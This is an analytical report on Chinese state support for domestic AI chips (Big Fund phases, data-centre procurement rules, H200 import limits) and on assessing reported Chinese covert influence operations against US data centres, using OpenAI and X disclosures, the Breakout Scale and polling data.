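At 30 per cent of peak speed, one Atlas 960 would need about two years. A cluster of 100,000 chips could do the same work in a month. If the memory estimates for 2027 are right, that cluster would use almost a third of the 960DTs Huawei could make that year.

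## State funding, guaranteed buyers and limits on foreign chips

Beijing's role in chip smuggling is hard to establish, but it has a declared policy of supporting Chinese-designed AI chips as substitutes for foreign ones. The state pays for factories, steers buyers towards Chinese chips and restricts foreign competition.

The Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, were adopted in October 2025 and call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software. They also endorse "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through industry, research and government. The programme aims for smart devices and AI agents to be in use across more than 90 per cent of their potential market by 2030. The two aims conflict in the short run, because spreading AI takes more computing power than Chinese factories can yet supply.

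A more detailed plan for electronics manufacturing followed on 15 September 2026. Its top priority for building industrial strength is "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits", according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). "Full-chain" covers design software, materials and machines as well as finished chips. Such targets are poor forecasts. DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* (2026) lists earlier goals of 40 per cent self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, made only about 16 per cent of the chips the country used in 2020.

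### The Big Fund

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, buys shares in chip companies with money from the finance ministry, state banks and other state-owned investors. It has had three phases:

| Phase | Registered | Capital (billion yuan) | Dollars at the time | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 | 138.7 | $22 billion | Factories, with some chip design and packaging |
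| II | 2019 | 204.2 | $29 billion | Factories, equipment and materials |
| III | 2024 | 344.0 | $47.5 billion | Equipment, materials and parts for AI chips, including memory |

Investors have promised the fund a total of about 687 billion yuan, or roughly $100 billion. This figure does not measure how much the fund has spent.

At the end of 2024, Phase III of China's national chip fund assigned about 93 billion yuan to its subsidiary Huaxin Dingxin. In October 2026, Yicai's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资至41.7亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026) reported that the subsidiary had taken 15 per cent of the Chinese foundry Hua Hong's new factory company in Wuxi, near Shanghai. The company's registered capital is $4.17 billion, so the stake comes to about $626 million, or 4.2 billion yuan. That is less than 5 per cent of the subsidiary's money and little more than 1 per cent of Phase III's. The subsidiary may not have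 paid it yet, because Chinese law generally gives shareholders five years to pay in registered capital.

The Wuxi money will not produce AI chips either. *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026) describes a factory for "specialty" processes, typically used for power chips and controllers in cars and appliances. The factory should start production by December 2027 and make about 55,000 wafers a month. Counting all state chip funding as support for AI chips would greatly overstate that support.

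Some large deals bring in no new money. In June 2026 the Big Fund became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's AI chips, as Cao reported in *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (2026). SMIC had issued new shares to buy the 49 per cent of its Beijing subsidiary that the fund and other investors owned. This tied the state more closely to SMIC but gave the company no cash for machines.

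### Local governments, insurers and the stock market

Local governments often invest more in a project than the Big Fund does. Wuxi's state-owned investors hold a 20 per cent stake, worth $834 million, in the Hua Hong factory company and had put 5.8 billion yuan into the previous phase. State insurers are also getting involved. Feng (2026) in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* describes a planned chip fund led by China Life as a response to Beijing's call for longer-term investment. China Life would supply 4.999 billion of the fund's 5 billion yuan, according to Li (2026) in *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*.

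Adding up such announcements can mean counting the same money several times, because state funds invest in companies that then invest in other funds. CXMT, a partly state-owned memory chip maker, leads a 3.91 billion yuan fund for long-term chip research. Its other investors include a Shanghai government fund with 20 per cent and an Alibaba affiliate with 10.2 per cent, according to Anadolu Agency's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu* (2026). Any total that includes both the state's investment in CXMT and CXMT's entire fund is too high.

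Chip designers have raised much of their recent money from ordinary investors. Moore Threads raised about 8 billion yuan in Shanghai in December 2025, and MetaX raised about 4.2 billion there two weeks later. Biren raised about $700 million in Hong Kong in January 2026. The state helped by speeding up approvals. The Shanghai exchange cleared Moore Threads' application in 88 days, although the company was losing money. Moore Threads' shares closed their first day at more than five times the offer price, but that gain went to shareholders, not to the company.

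### Cheaper electricity

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Centres with Nvidia chips did not qualify. The provinces acted after internet companies complained that Chinese chips used 30 to 50 per cent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same output. At half the electricity price, a Chinese chip that needs 40 per cent more electricity would cost 30 per cent less to power than an H20 at full price (1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7).

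The electricity discount is a weak incentive compared with the price of the chips. At 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, halving the electricity bill for Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 saves about $170,000 a year on a system with perhaps $7.7 million worth of chips. The discount removes an objection to Chinese chips but would not persuade a company that thought an Nvidia system would do the job much better.

### How Beijing restricted foreign chips

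Most of these restrictions are known only from people who described them to journalists. Officials often give instructions by telephone or in meetings and can change them without notice.

- May 2023: China's internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American memory maker. StratNews Global's *China Orders State-Funded Data Centres To Use Domestic AI Chips* treats this as a forerunner of the later measures.
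- August 2025: Washington had just let H20 sales resume, but Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work.
- September 2025: The internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made to fit the American limits.
- November 2025: Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips.
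- December 2025: Reuters reported that chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers.
- July 2026: Officials offered companies limited permission to buy H200s, according to *The Information*.
- September 2026: The industry ministry signalled that it would approve purchases of the RTX Pro 5500, Nvidia's newest chip within the American limits.

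The data-centre rule could have the widest effect, because most Chinese data centres have received some state funding. *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters story carried by Free Malaysia Today, reports that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove their foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials decided case by case on projects further along. A private company's project in the north-west was stopped before construction began because it had planned to use Nvidia chips. The story's two sources did not know whether the rule applied nationwide or only in some provinces.

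Reuters counted more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data centres since 2021, about as much as the three phases of the Big Fund combined. Only part of that money can go to chipmakers, because it also pays for buildings and power equipment, but it gives officials strong influence over what data centres buy.

Reuters' sources said that officials relax the 50% quota for Chinese equipment on advanced production lines where no suitable Chinese machine exists, and those are the lines that make AI chips.

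### Where H200 purchases stand

American licences cover far more H200s than Beijing has let in. In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s for training but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference. This division reflects the technical strengths of Chinese chips, which are better suited to inference than to training. Beijing could approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

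The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each buyer's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. The American terms cover only users in China (including Hong Kong) and Macau, so Hong Kong is one of the very few places that meet both governments' rules. This helps explain the stockpile of about 600,000 H200s there. Running them all would take roughly 750 megawatts, as much as eight large data centres, so most have probably not been installed.

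Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of the chips, and small numbers more had reached the mainland through intermediaries. In November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and left them out of its forecast, but it did not say whether the halt was permanent, AsiaOne reported. The stock in Hong Kong could still supply the mainland if Beijing changed its mind.

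Prices suggest that buyers want many more H200s. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, though the quote may not have led to a sale. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports a firmer figure from a university's procurement result of 21 October, which listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. The purchase suggests that the preference for Chinese chips has exceptions even at publicly funded institutions.

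### What is still foreign

A chip industry is fully shielded from American controls only if it can keep producing without American tools, software or memory, and without the allied suppliers and foreign foundries that Washington can press to stop selling. China has replaced some of these inputs, but the advanced end of the chain still depends on others:

| Input | Chinese supply | Still foreign |
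|---|---|---|
| Design software | Tools for some steps | Complete tool sets for advanced chips, mainly American |
| Compute dies | SMIC | Leftover TSMC dies in some chips |
| Lithography machines | Machines for older chips; an EUV prototype | ASML's DUV machines for advanced chips |
| Other chipmaking machines | Strong in etching and cleaning | Much inspection and ion-implantation equipment |
| Materials | Many gases and wafers | Advanced light-sensitive coatings, mainly Japanese |
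| HBM | CXMT, not yet in volume | Stockpiled and smuggled Korean stacks |
| Packaging | Several large companies | Some bonding machines, including Dutch ones |

How quickly a cut-off would hurt depends on the input. Chipmakers use up memory stacks as they produce chips, and coatings spoil within months. A lithography machine can run for decades, but only with spare parts and regular servicing. Design software keeps working until its licence expires, though a designer that can't get updates will struggle with newer processes. Washington restricted sales of this software to China in May 2025 but lifted the restriction in July, before it was clear how long Chinese designers could manage without it.

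Chinese equipment makers are gaining ground. Their machines made up about 35 per cent of those installed in factories in China in 2025, up from about 25 per cent a year earlier, as Wang reported in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (2026). Measured by the money spent on new equipment, their share was only about 23 per cent, according to 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. If the first figure counts machines, the average Chinese machine cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one:

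(23 ÷ 35) ÷ (77 ÷ 65) ≈ 0.55

This suggests that Chinese suppliers are mostly winning orders for the simpler machines. The 35 per cent figure probably refers to machines installed during the year, because the share of all machines in use could hardly have risen by ten percentage points in a year while foreign suppliers still received most of the spending.

YMTC, which makes flash memory for storage, plans to buy up to 70 per cent of the equipment for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers, well above the share in its existing factories, according to Wang (2026), in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*. But its advanced products still depend on foreign machines, as Li (2026) notes in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*. One missing machine can stop a production line, so losing access to foreign equipment could still halt a factory whose equipment is 70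 per cent Chinese.

### Market share and revenue

In 2025 Nvidia said its share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent in 2022 to zero. The market research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia supplied about 55 per cent of the AI chips sold in China over the whole of 2025, and Chinese companies about 41 per cent. Both can be right, because Nvidia was describing its sales in the autumn, while IDC's figures include the months when the H20 was on sale. Nvidia also had a reason to stress the loss, since it was lobbying Washington for permission to sell.

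Hart cites a projection that Huawei will have about 60 per cent of the market by the end of 2026. Huawei's share has risen partly because it sells more chips and partly because its competitors can't sell theirs. Counting chips gives a Huawei chip the same weight as a much faster Nvidia one.

Company revenue is a better measure of growth, but a weak starting period can exaggerate it. Hart reports that Biren's revenue rose nearly 2,000 per cent in the first half of 2026, to $183.9 million. That fits Biren's listing prospectus, which gives revenue of 58.9 million yuan, or a little under $9 million, for the first half of 2025. But that half was unusually weak, since the prospectus gives 336.8 million yuan for the whole of 2024. Compared with the average half-year of 2024, Biren's revenue rose about sevenfold. That is still very fast growth, but Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China in a single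 quarter of 2026 were 13 times Biren's revenue for the half-year.

Cambricon's accounts are stronger evidence that a Chinese designer can build a profitable business. Its revenue rose from about 65 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to 2.88 billion in the first half of 2025, when it made a profit of about 1 billion. The increase came before the data-centre rule and before officials began discouraging H20 purchases in August. Some of it may be due to the American restriction on the H20 in April 2025 rather than to Chinese policy.

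### What the companies order when they can

In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500s, worth over $35 billion. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million, while Nvidia expected to make at most 3 million for all customers worldwide in 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The RTX Pro 5500 is a workstation chip, much weaker than Nvidia's best data-centre chips.

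These orders probably exaggerate demand. One source said that Nvidia had told partners they might receive only 5 to 10 per cent of their orders, which gives buyers a reason to order far more than they need. At those rates, the three companies would get 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Firmer evidence comes from a stock exchange filing in which Tansun Technology, a smaller buyer listed in Shenzhen, disclosed a purchase of 20,000 cards and warned that deliveries might be late or reduced, as 권 reported in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (2026).

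권 adds that Chinese companies had been reluctant to buy the similar RTX Pro 6000D in 2025 because they thought it overpriced, so the regulator was only partly responsible for its weak sales. The 6000D's price in China has since doubled, and companies want the new card mainly for inference, which officials had wanted Chinese chips to handle. The ministry asked companies how many cards they planned to buy and for what use, and told some that it intended to approve the purchases, according to *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). Beijing seems willing to relax its preference for domestic chips when Chinese suppliers can't meet demand.

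### Do guaranteed orders help?

Critics say that protection slows Chinese AI developers and wastes public money. The H200s in Hong Kong are good evidence of the slowdown. By keeping them out, Beijing is denying its developers about 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of the 900,000 to 1.1 million that all Chinese chipmakers together will probably supply in 2026. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei chips is another example, although the public record doesn't establish how much official pressure influenced that choice.

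Some of the money has been wasted. The chip company HSMC announced a 128 billion yuan factory in Wuhan, won local government backing and collapsed without making a commercial chip. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained the head of the Big Fund and several colleagues. But the fund also invested in SMIC and YMTC, which now make chips that China would otherwise have to import. A programme can waste a large share of its money and still achieve its aim if the state cares more about having a supplier than about earning a return.

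Defenders of the policy reply that chipmakers improve by producing. Engineers find defects by running wafers, and programmers fix software when customers complain. Without guaranteed buyers, early Chinese chips would lose to Nvidia's and their makers would never get that experience. The growth in Chinese equipment sales fits this argument, since factories that have to try local machines can help the manufacturers improve them. But American controls were also pushing factories to buy Chinese machines, so it's unclear how much of the growth came from Beijing's rules.

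The argument is weaker for AI chips in 2026. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, mainly because it is short of memory, so more guaranteed orders would not increase its output. Huawei would probably have lost few sales this year if China had let in the 600,000 H200s. The case for keeping them out is stronger for later years. A new factory takes several years to pay for itself, and investors may hesitate to fund one if Washington could allow large sales of Nvidia chips to China just as it opens. A promise to protect the market in 2029 would address that worry without keeping out chips that developers need now, but investors might not believe it if Beijing had relaxed its limits at the first shortage.

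Guaranteed orders also don't reach every key supplier. CXMT earns more from ordinary memory than from HBM, so strong demand for Huawei's chips gives it little reason to switch production to HBM unless Huawei pays more for it or the state intervenes. If CXMT expands HBM production while ordinary memory remains more profitable, that will be better evidence of effective state direction than rising revenue at chip designers whose customers have few alternatives.

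## How to identify a covert influence campaign and measure its effect

China's third reported instrument is covert influence on American opinion. A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion by people who hide who they are or whom they work for. In 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the social network X reported Chinese influence operations against the data centres where American companies train and run AI. If such operations led enough communities to reject data centres, they could slow American AI development at very little cost to China.

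A headline about Chinese bots campaigning against data centres usually implies that the accounts are fake, that people in China run them, that the Chinese state directs those people, and that the posts have changed Americans' minds. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because the Chinese state can direct a campaign of fake accounts without anyone noticing its posts.

### What evidence supports each claim

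An inauthentic account is a social media account that misrepresents who runs it. Investigators look for groups of accounts that appeared within the same few weeks, have almost no followers, use similar wording and repost one another. Whether an account is inauthentic does not depend on whether its posts are true, so an operator's account posing as a mother in Ohio is inauthentic even if it shares accurate news.

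The platforms have the best evidence of where an operator is. They can see login patterns, device details and IP addresses, which give a connection's approximate location. Outsiders mostly rely on language, posting hours and links to known networks. All of these signs can mislead. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a connection seem to come from another country, and people in Singapore also write in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China.

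State direction is harder to prove. Renée DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that technical signals may convince a platform that a network operates from China without revealing who runs it or whether the government directs it. Proving government direction takes evidence of an official order or payment, as it does with chip smuggling.

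A campaign's effect on opinion is the hardest to measure. Researchers would ideally poll the target audience before, during and after a campaign, but they usually discover it when it is already under way. They also rarely know what the operators wanted. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) gives the example of two opposing rallies that a Russian group secretly organised in Houston in 2016. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. Without knowing the aim, an outsider can't tell whether the operators were pleased.

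### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo's solution is to measure how far a message spreads, since people can't be persuaded by something they never encounter. His scale has six categories:

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no spread beyond the community where it began | A Polish campaign on Twitter in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
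| Two | One platform with some spread, or several platforms with none | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter that got reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Several platforms, with spread on each | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before newspapers covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media | Tweets by Russian false accounts that the *Los Angeles Times* embedded in an article in 2017 |
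| Five | Celebrities or leading politicians | The musician Roger Waters' repetition of a false claim about Syrian rescue workers |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The Russian theft and release of Democratic Party emails in 2016, which led party officials to resign |

A message "breaks out" when somebody outside the operation passes it to a new audience. Reposts by the operation's own accounts don't count, so investigators have to check who reposted it. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024) describes a network in which 165 bots promoted the posts of ten other accounts. The three most promoted accounts got more than 4,700 reposts and quotes from the bots in a year. Someone who looked only at the totals might have thought the accounts had a modest following.

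A high category shows that a message had the chance to persuade many people, not that it did. A successful operation can also get a low category if it never tried to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* criticizes the scale for this, arguing that it is a poor fit for operations that rely on building relationships inside a community. If an operator spends months befriending a popular YouTuber, the scale registers nothing until the YouTuber repeats the message.

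### "Data Center Bandwagon"

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.) Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* dates the accounts' activity to late 2025 and early 2026.

OpenAI named the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its users asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Likely inauthentic accounts posing as Americans then posted these on X beside links to real news stories. Many of the posts were about a "capacity auction", in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. Households do eventually bear much of the cost. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash.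 A researcher checked* identifies the auction as one held by PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. The price reached the permitted maximum of $333.44 per megawatt per day, or about $122 a year for each kilowatt.

There is good evidence that the operators were in China. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts written as if by Americans from various backgrounds. They used VPNs, which people in China need to reach ChatGPT because OpenAI doesn't allow access from there. They also had ChatGPT edit their work reports, one of which discussed how to build believable personas on Facebook and keep the accounts running.

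OpenAI concludes that the operators probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that works for provincial governments. It doesn't name the company. The team also asked ChatGPT to write insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", but ChatGPT refused. Requests like this make government customers more plausible, because a commercial client would have little use for such insults.

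The state probably paid for some of this team's work, but there is no public evidence that any official ordered the posts about data centres. Funding from a provincial government would not show that the central leadership was involved. A contractor that has to deliver a certain number of anti-American posts might pick whatever subject is in the news. Masley reports in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* that Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, doubts that a government serious about shaping this debate would use OpenAI's own product. That is a reasonable doubt about central direction, but it doesn't rule out a careless contractor working for a government client.

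OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" and did not give this campaign a Breakout Scale rating. The data-centre posts that OpenAI reproduced were on X, which would put them in Category One. But OpenAI also says the group posted on several platforms, which by Nimmo's definitions would put the whole operation in Category Two even if nobody outside it reacted.

The scale can miss one of the group's tactics. Posing as Chinese immigrants in the United States, the operators drafted messages urging a former Chinese police officer, who now lives there, to talk about America's "dark side" on YouTube. OpenAI doesn't report whether this worked, but a sympathetic video from a real person with a real audience could have had more influence than all the comic strips.

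### "Tech and Tariffs"

The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", made cartoons and short comments attacking American trade and technology policy. In one cartoon, President Trump swings a mallet labelled "Tech Dominance" at a wall labelled "Global Future". The users told ChatGPT to leave China and President Xi out of the pictures. They also asked for comments in Italian, Japanese and Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, so Americans were only one of their audiences.

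These users also wrote in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs. Their vocabulary resembled that of China's police. They asked for assessments of the "public opinion risk" from protests, petitions, school bullying and crowd movements in Shanghai. One called its accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for people who flood websites with coordinated comments. A police officer or a contractor who prepares reports for the police might write this way, and OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

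OpenAI connects the group to other X accounts that falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. None of those accounts seems to have posted text written by ChatGPT, so OpenAI relied on their public behaviour. The accounts reposted material from "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and once, accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. The connection is plausible, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the prompts, because separate spam networks sometimes promote the same material.

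OpenAI rated this campaign Category One. Most of its posts got little or no visible reaction, and OpenAI found no sign that real accounts with large followings had spread the story about stolen data. Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale, is now a principal investigator at OpenAI, so the company at least had expert knowledge of the categories.

OpenAI also suggests a motive. The data-theft claims came after Trump announced an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and a Communist Party meeting made AI a priority of the next five-year plan. The tariff alone would explain a wave of anti-American cartoons. The plan is weak evidence that the state directed the campaign, because it names so many industries that almost any American technology company is in one of them.

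### The rare-earth precedent

Better evidence of Chinese interest in a specific American industry comes from 2022. That year the Spamouflage network, which the security company Mandiant calls DRAGONBRIDGE, campaigned against Lynas, an Australian mining company that planned to process rare earths in Texas. Rare earths are metals used in magnets and electronics, and China dominates their production. FDD (2026) says the operators posed as Texans to encourage local opposition. According to Masley, they warned of radioactive contamination, cancer and birth defects.

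The network then targeted two more companies, Appia in Canada and USA Rare Earth, after announcements of new production in North America. Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute judged that the aim was to damage competitors of China's rare-earth industry. The choice of targets supports that judgement, because a spammer seeking attention would have had little reason to pick three obscure mining companies.

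The rare-earth campaign makes it more believable that someone in China would impersonate American residents to obstruct an industrial project. It doesn't show that the same people were behind "Data Center Bandwagon", whose known posts attacked the whole data-centre industry when Americans were already arguing about it. Mandiant found that the rare-earth campaign also got little engagement, so it is better evidence of intent than of ability.

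### X's announcement of August 2026

On 27 August, X said it had identified a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports that about 200 of them, or 0.1 per cent, had posted about AI and energy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". The posts covered electricity prices, strain on the grid and data-centre operators enriching themselves at the public's expense.

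Some reports gave the total number of accounts in the farm as the number that mentioned data centres. For example, a summary in KSL's *The AI arms race could come down to a propaganda war* attributes arguments against data centres to all 200,000 accounts, a figure 1,000 times too high. If data centres had been a priority for whoever ran the farm, more than one account in a thousand would probably have mentioned them.

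X published some sample posts but did not disclose:

- who ran the accounts, or which accounts they were
- what connected them to China
- how many people saw or reacted to the posts
- what the other 199,800 accounts were doing
- whether the 200 formed a separate campaign or were part of a general spam operation.

Linvill found part of the answer by searching data that Clemson keeps from accounts X has suspended. He looked for "capacityauction", an unusual hashtag visible in X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January 2026, and at least 59 accounts that had received no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he told Business Insider, according to TNW, which had not reviewed his spreadsheet.

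His count is probably incomplete, because it covers one hashtag and OpenAI lists two others that the campaign used. At two or three posts each, 59 accounts would have produced between 118 and 177 posts, so some must have lacked the hashtag. All 200 accounts would have produced 400 to 600 posts, which is still very little on a platform where people post hundreds of millions of times a day.

"No real humans" is also a little too strong, because people can see a post without reacting to it. *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson study of a different network in 2024, found that a typical post got several dozen views even though the accounts had few genuine followers. Those accounts posted only replies, which put their posts in front of other people's audiences. At 50 views each, 600 posts would have had 30,000 views.

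X and OpenAI were mostly describing the same campaign. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* reports that the pictures X published had already appeared in OpenAI's June report, and Linvill calls the two "very, very clearly connected". Two companies with different data concluded that the accounts were false and Chinese, which strengthens the case that they were. But counting one Chinese campaign in June and another in August would count the same campaign twice, and it had been over for months by August.

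### Effort and impact

DiResta's main warning is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". The number of accounts or posts measures effort, and AI has greatly reduced the work needed to produce them. A company that once needed a writer and an illustrator for each comic strip can now make hundreds in an afternoon, so large numbers are weaker evidence of the resources behind a campaign than they used to be.

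Her best example comes from the 2022 midterm elections. Twitter, as X was then called, gave outside researchers the posts of six networks that had targeted the elections, three linked to China and three to Iran. Of 705,864 tweets, 592,333 received no likes:

592,333 ÷ 705,864 ≈ 84%

The other 16 per cent did not necessarily reach voters either, because some of the likes may have come from the networks' own accounts. The averages hide a few exceptions, including the most successful tweet, which had 31,303 engagements, and one Iranian network that found something of an audience. The figures combine the two countries, so they can't show how the Chinese networks did on their own. But DiResta says that most Chinese operations of the past seven years have followed the same pattern of mass posting, mediocre content and no engagement.

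### Is China driving the opposition to data centres?

The strongest claim is that China has caused much of the opposition to data centres. A weaker claim is that China is amplifying that opposition, which can be true even if the amplification has no effect. Owen (2026) writes in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* that people linked to the Communist Party have "aggressively amplified" opponents of data centres, but the covert accounts found so far don't justify the word "aggressively".

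Polls help test the stronger version. The table combines results reported by Walker, Masley and Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) with a Gallup poll cited in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026).

| Pollster | Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | August 2025 | A data centre nearby | Evenly split |
| University of Pennsylvania | February and March 2026 | New ones in the area | 49% opposed |
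| Gallup | Published May 2026 | Construction in the community | 71% opposed |
| Heatmap | May 2026 | A data centre nearby | 71% opposed, 21% in favour |
| Harvard and MIT | Reported June 2026 | Data centres in the area | 32% opposed, 40% in favour |
| University of Pennsylvania | August 2026 | New ones in the area | 61% opposed |
| YouGov | August 2026 | Effect on the country | 47% bad, 24% good |

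The polls differ too much to compare one pollster's results with another's. Their wording varies, and a poll that offers a neutral answer will usually find less opposition. Gallup's 71 per cent and Pennsylvania's 61 per cent therefore do not show that opposition fell over the summer. The two Pennsylvania surveys are comparable, and in them opposition rose 12 percentage points in about five months.

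The United States has about 270 million adults, so 12 points is roughly 32 million people. The 90 posts that Linvill found all date from January, before the first of the two surveys. Even if he missed nine posts out of ten, each post would have had to change the minds of about 36,000 people, weeks or months after X suspended the account. The Heatmap polls were taken on either side of January, so the timing argument doesn't apply to them, but the problem of scale is the same.

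Opposition was also well under way before the campaign began. By mid-2025 local opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects, according to Masley, while the activity in OpenAI's report starts late that year. He traces the popular complaint about water use to American newspapers. Google searches for "AI water" first jumped in May 2025, when Bloomberg and *The New York Times* published widely shared articles on the subject. Masley thinks much of the opposition is misinformed, so he has no obvious reason to defend it against the charge of foreign influence.

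Residents have ordinary reasons to object to data centres. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) lists electricity bills, water use and noise from cooling systems. American electricity prices rose 6.9 per cent in the year to February 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs figure reported by Engadget, though data centres are not the only cause. The objections also cross party lines. Fortune (2026) reports that 75 per cent of Democrats and about 63 per cent of Republicans in Gallup's poll opposed construction.

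Politicians' explanations of their decisions are also useful evidence. In August Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze data-centre construction. He said on Fox News that China was trying to influence the debate but that his decision had "nothing to do with China" and came from listening to constituents. Any governor would prefer to credit the voters, but Abbott's explanation is more credible because he could have blamed China for the opposition and let construction continue.

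### Foreign accounts with other motives

Industry groups have cited anti-data-centre posts from abroad as signs of a campaign by China or its proxies. Their examples, according to Axios, include accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland, and a Facebook page called "Indiana Life" that has 44,000 followers and is run from Bangladesh. The locations alone don't support that conclusion, and several of the posts repeated news that American media had reported.

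Money is a simpler explanation than covert influence. 404 Media's *AI Grifters Are Making Anti Data Center Slop With AI* found pages that mass-produce AI-generated images to earn money from advertising and links. Many of their pictures of data centres had thousands of likes, far more than any known post from the Chinese campaign. Their owners post whatever Americans will click on, so the pages' success is a sign that Americans already disliked data centres.

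By June 2026, Graphika, a social media analysis company, had followed the debate on several platforms for a year. It told WIRED (*China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*) that Americans were leading the debate and that it had seen no organised foreign campaign, with two possible exceptions: a network of AI-generated characters that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, and the Facebook pages with administrators in Bangladesh.

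Chinese state media also openly criticise American data centres, but because they do so openly, this is propaganda, not a covert operation. Masley summarises a study by the research firm Alethea that found about 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026. Much of the Chinese material seemed meant for readers in China. Linvill told NPR that state media were more interested in promoting China's own data centres.

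Social media analysis can miss covert funding. Linvill told NPR that he couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers or others, which would leave few traces on social media. Several members of Congress want claims about money for activist groups investigated, and testing those claims requires financial evidence.

### Why disrupt a campaign that failed?

DiResta argues that influence operations are worth disrupting even when they fail to reach an audience, because a network that nobody removes can build up credibility. A two-year-old account with 5,000 followers and a history of posts about gardening is much more useful to an operator than one created last week. The work report that OpenAI found shows that these operators wanted durable accounts like this.

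The lack of an audience may also be partly a result of enforcement. Linvill thinks X probably suspended the accounts before they could attract followers. If so, the lack of an audience is a reason to keep removing such accounts. Early suspensions would also make known campaigns a biased sample, because the ones that platforms catch early will look the least effective. A hidden campaign could be doing better, but one that changed millions of minds would have to reach millions of people, and it would be surprising if Graphika and Clemson had both missed it.

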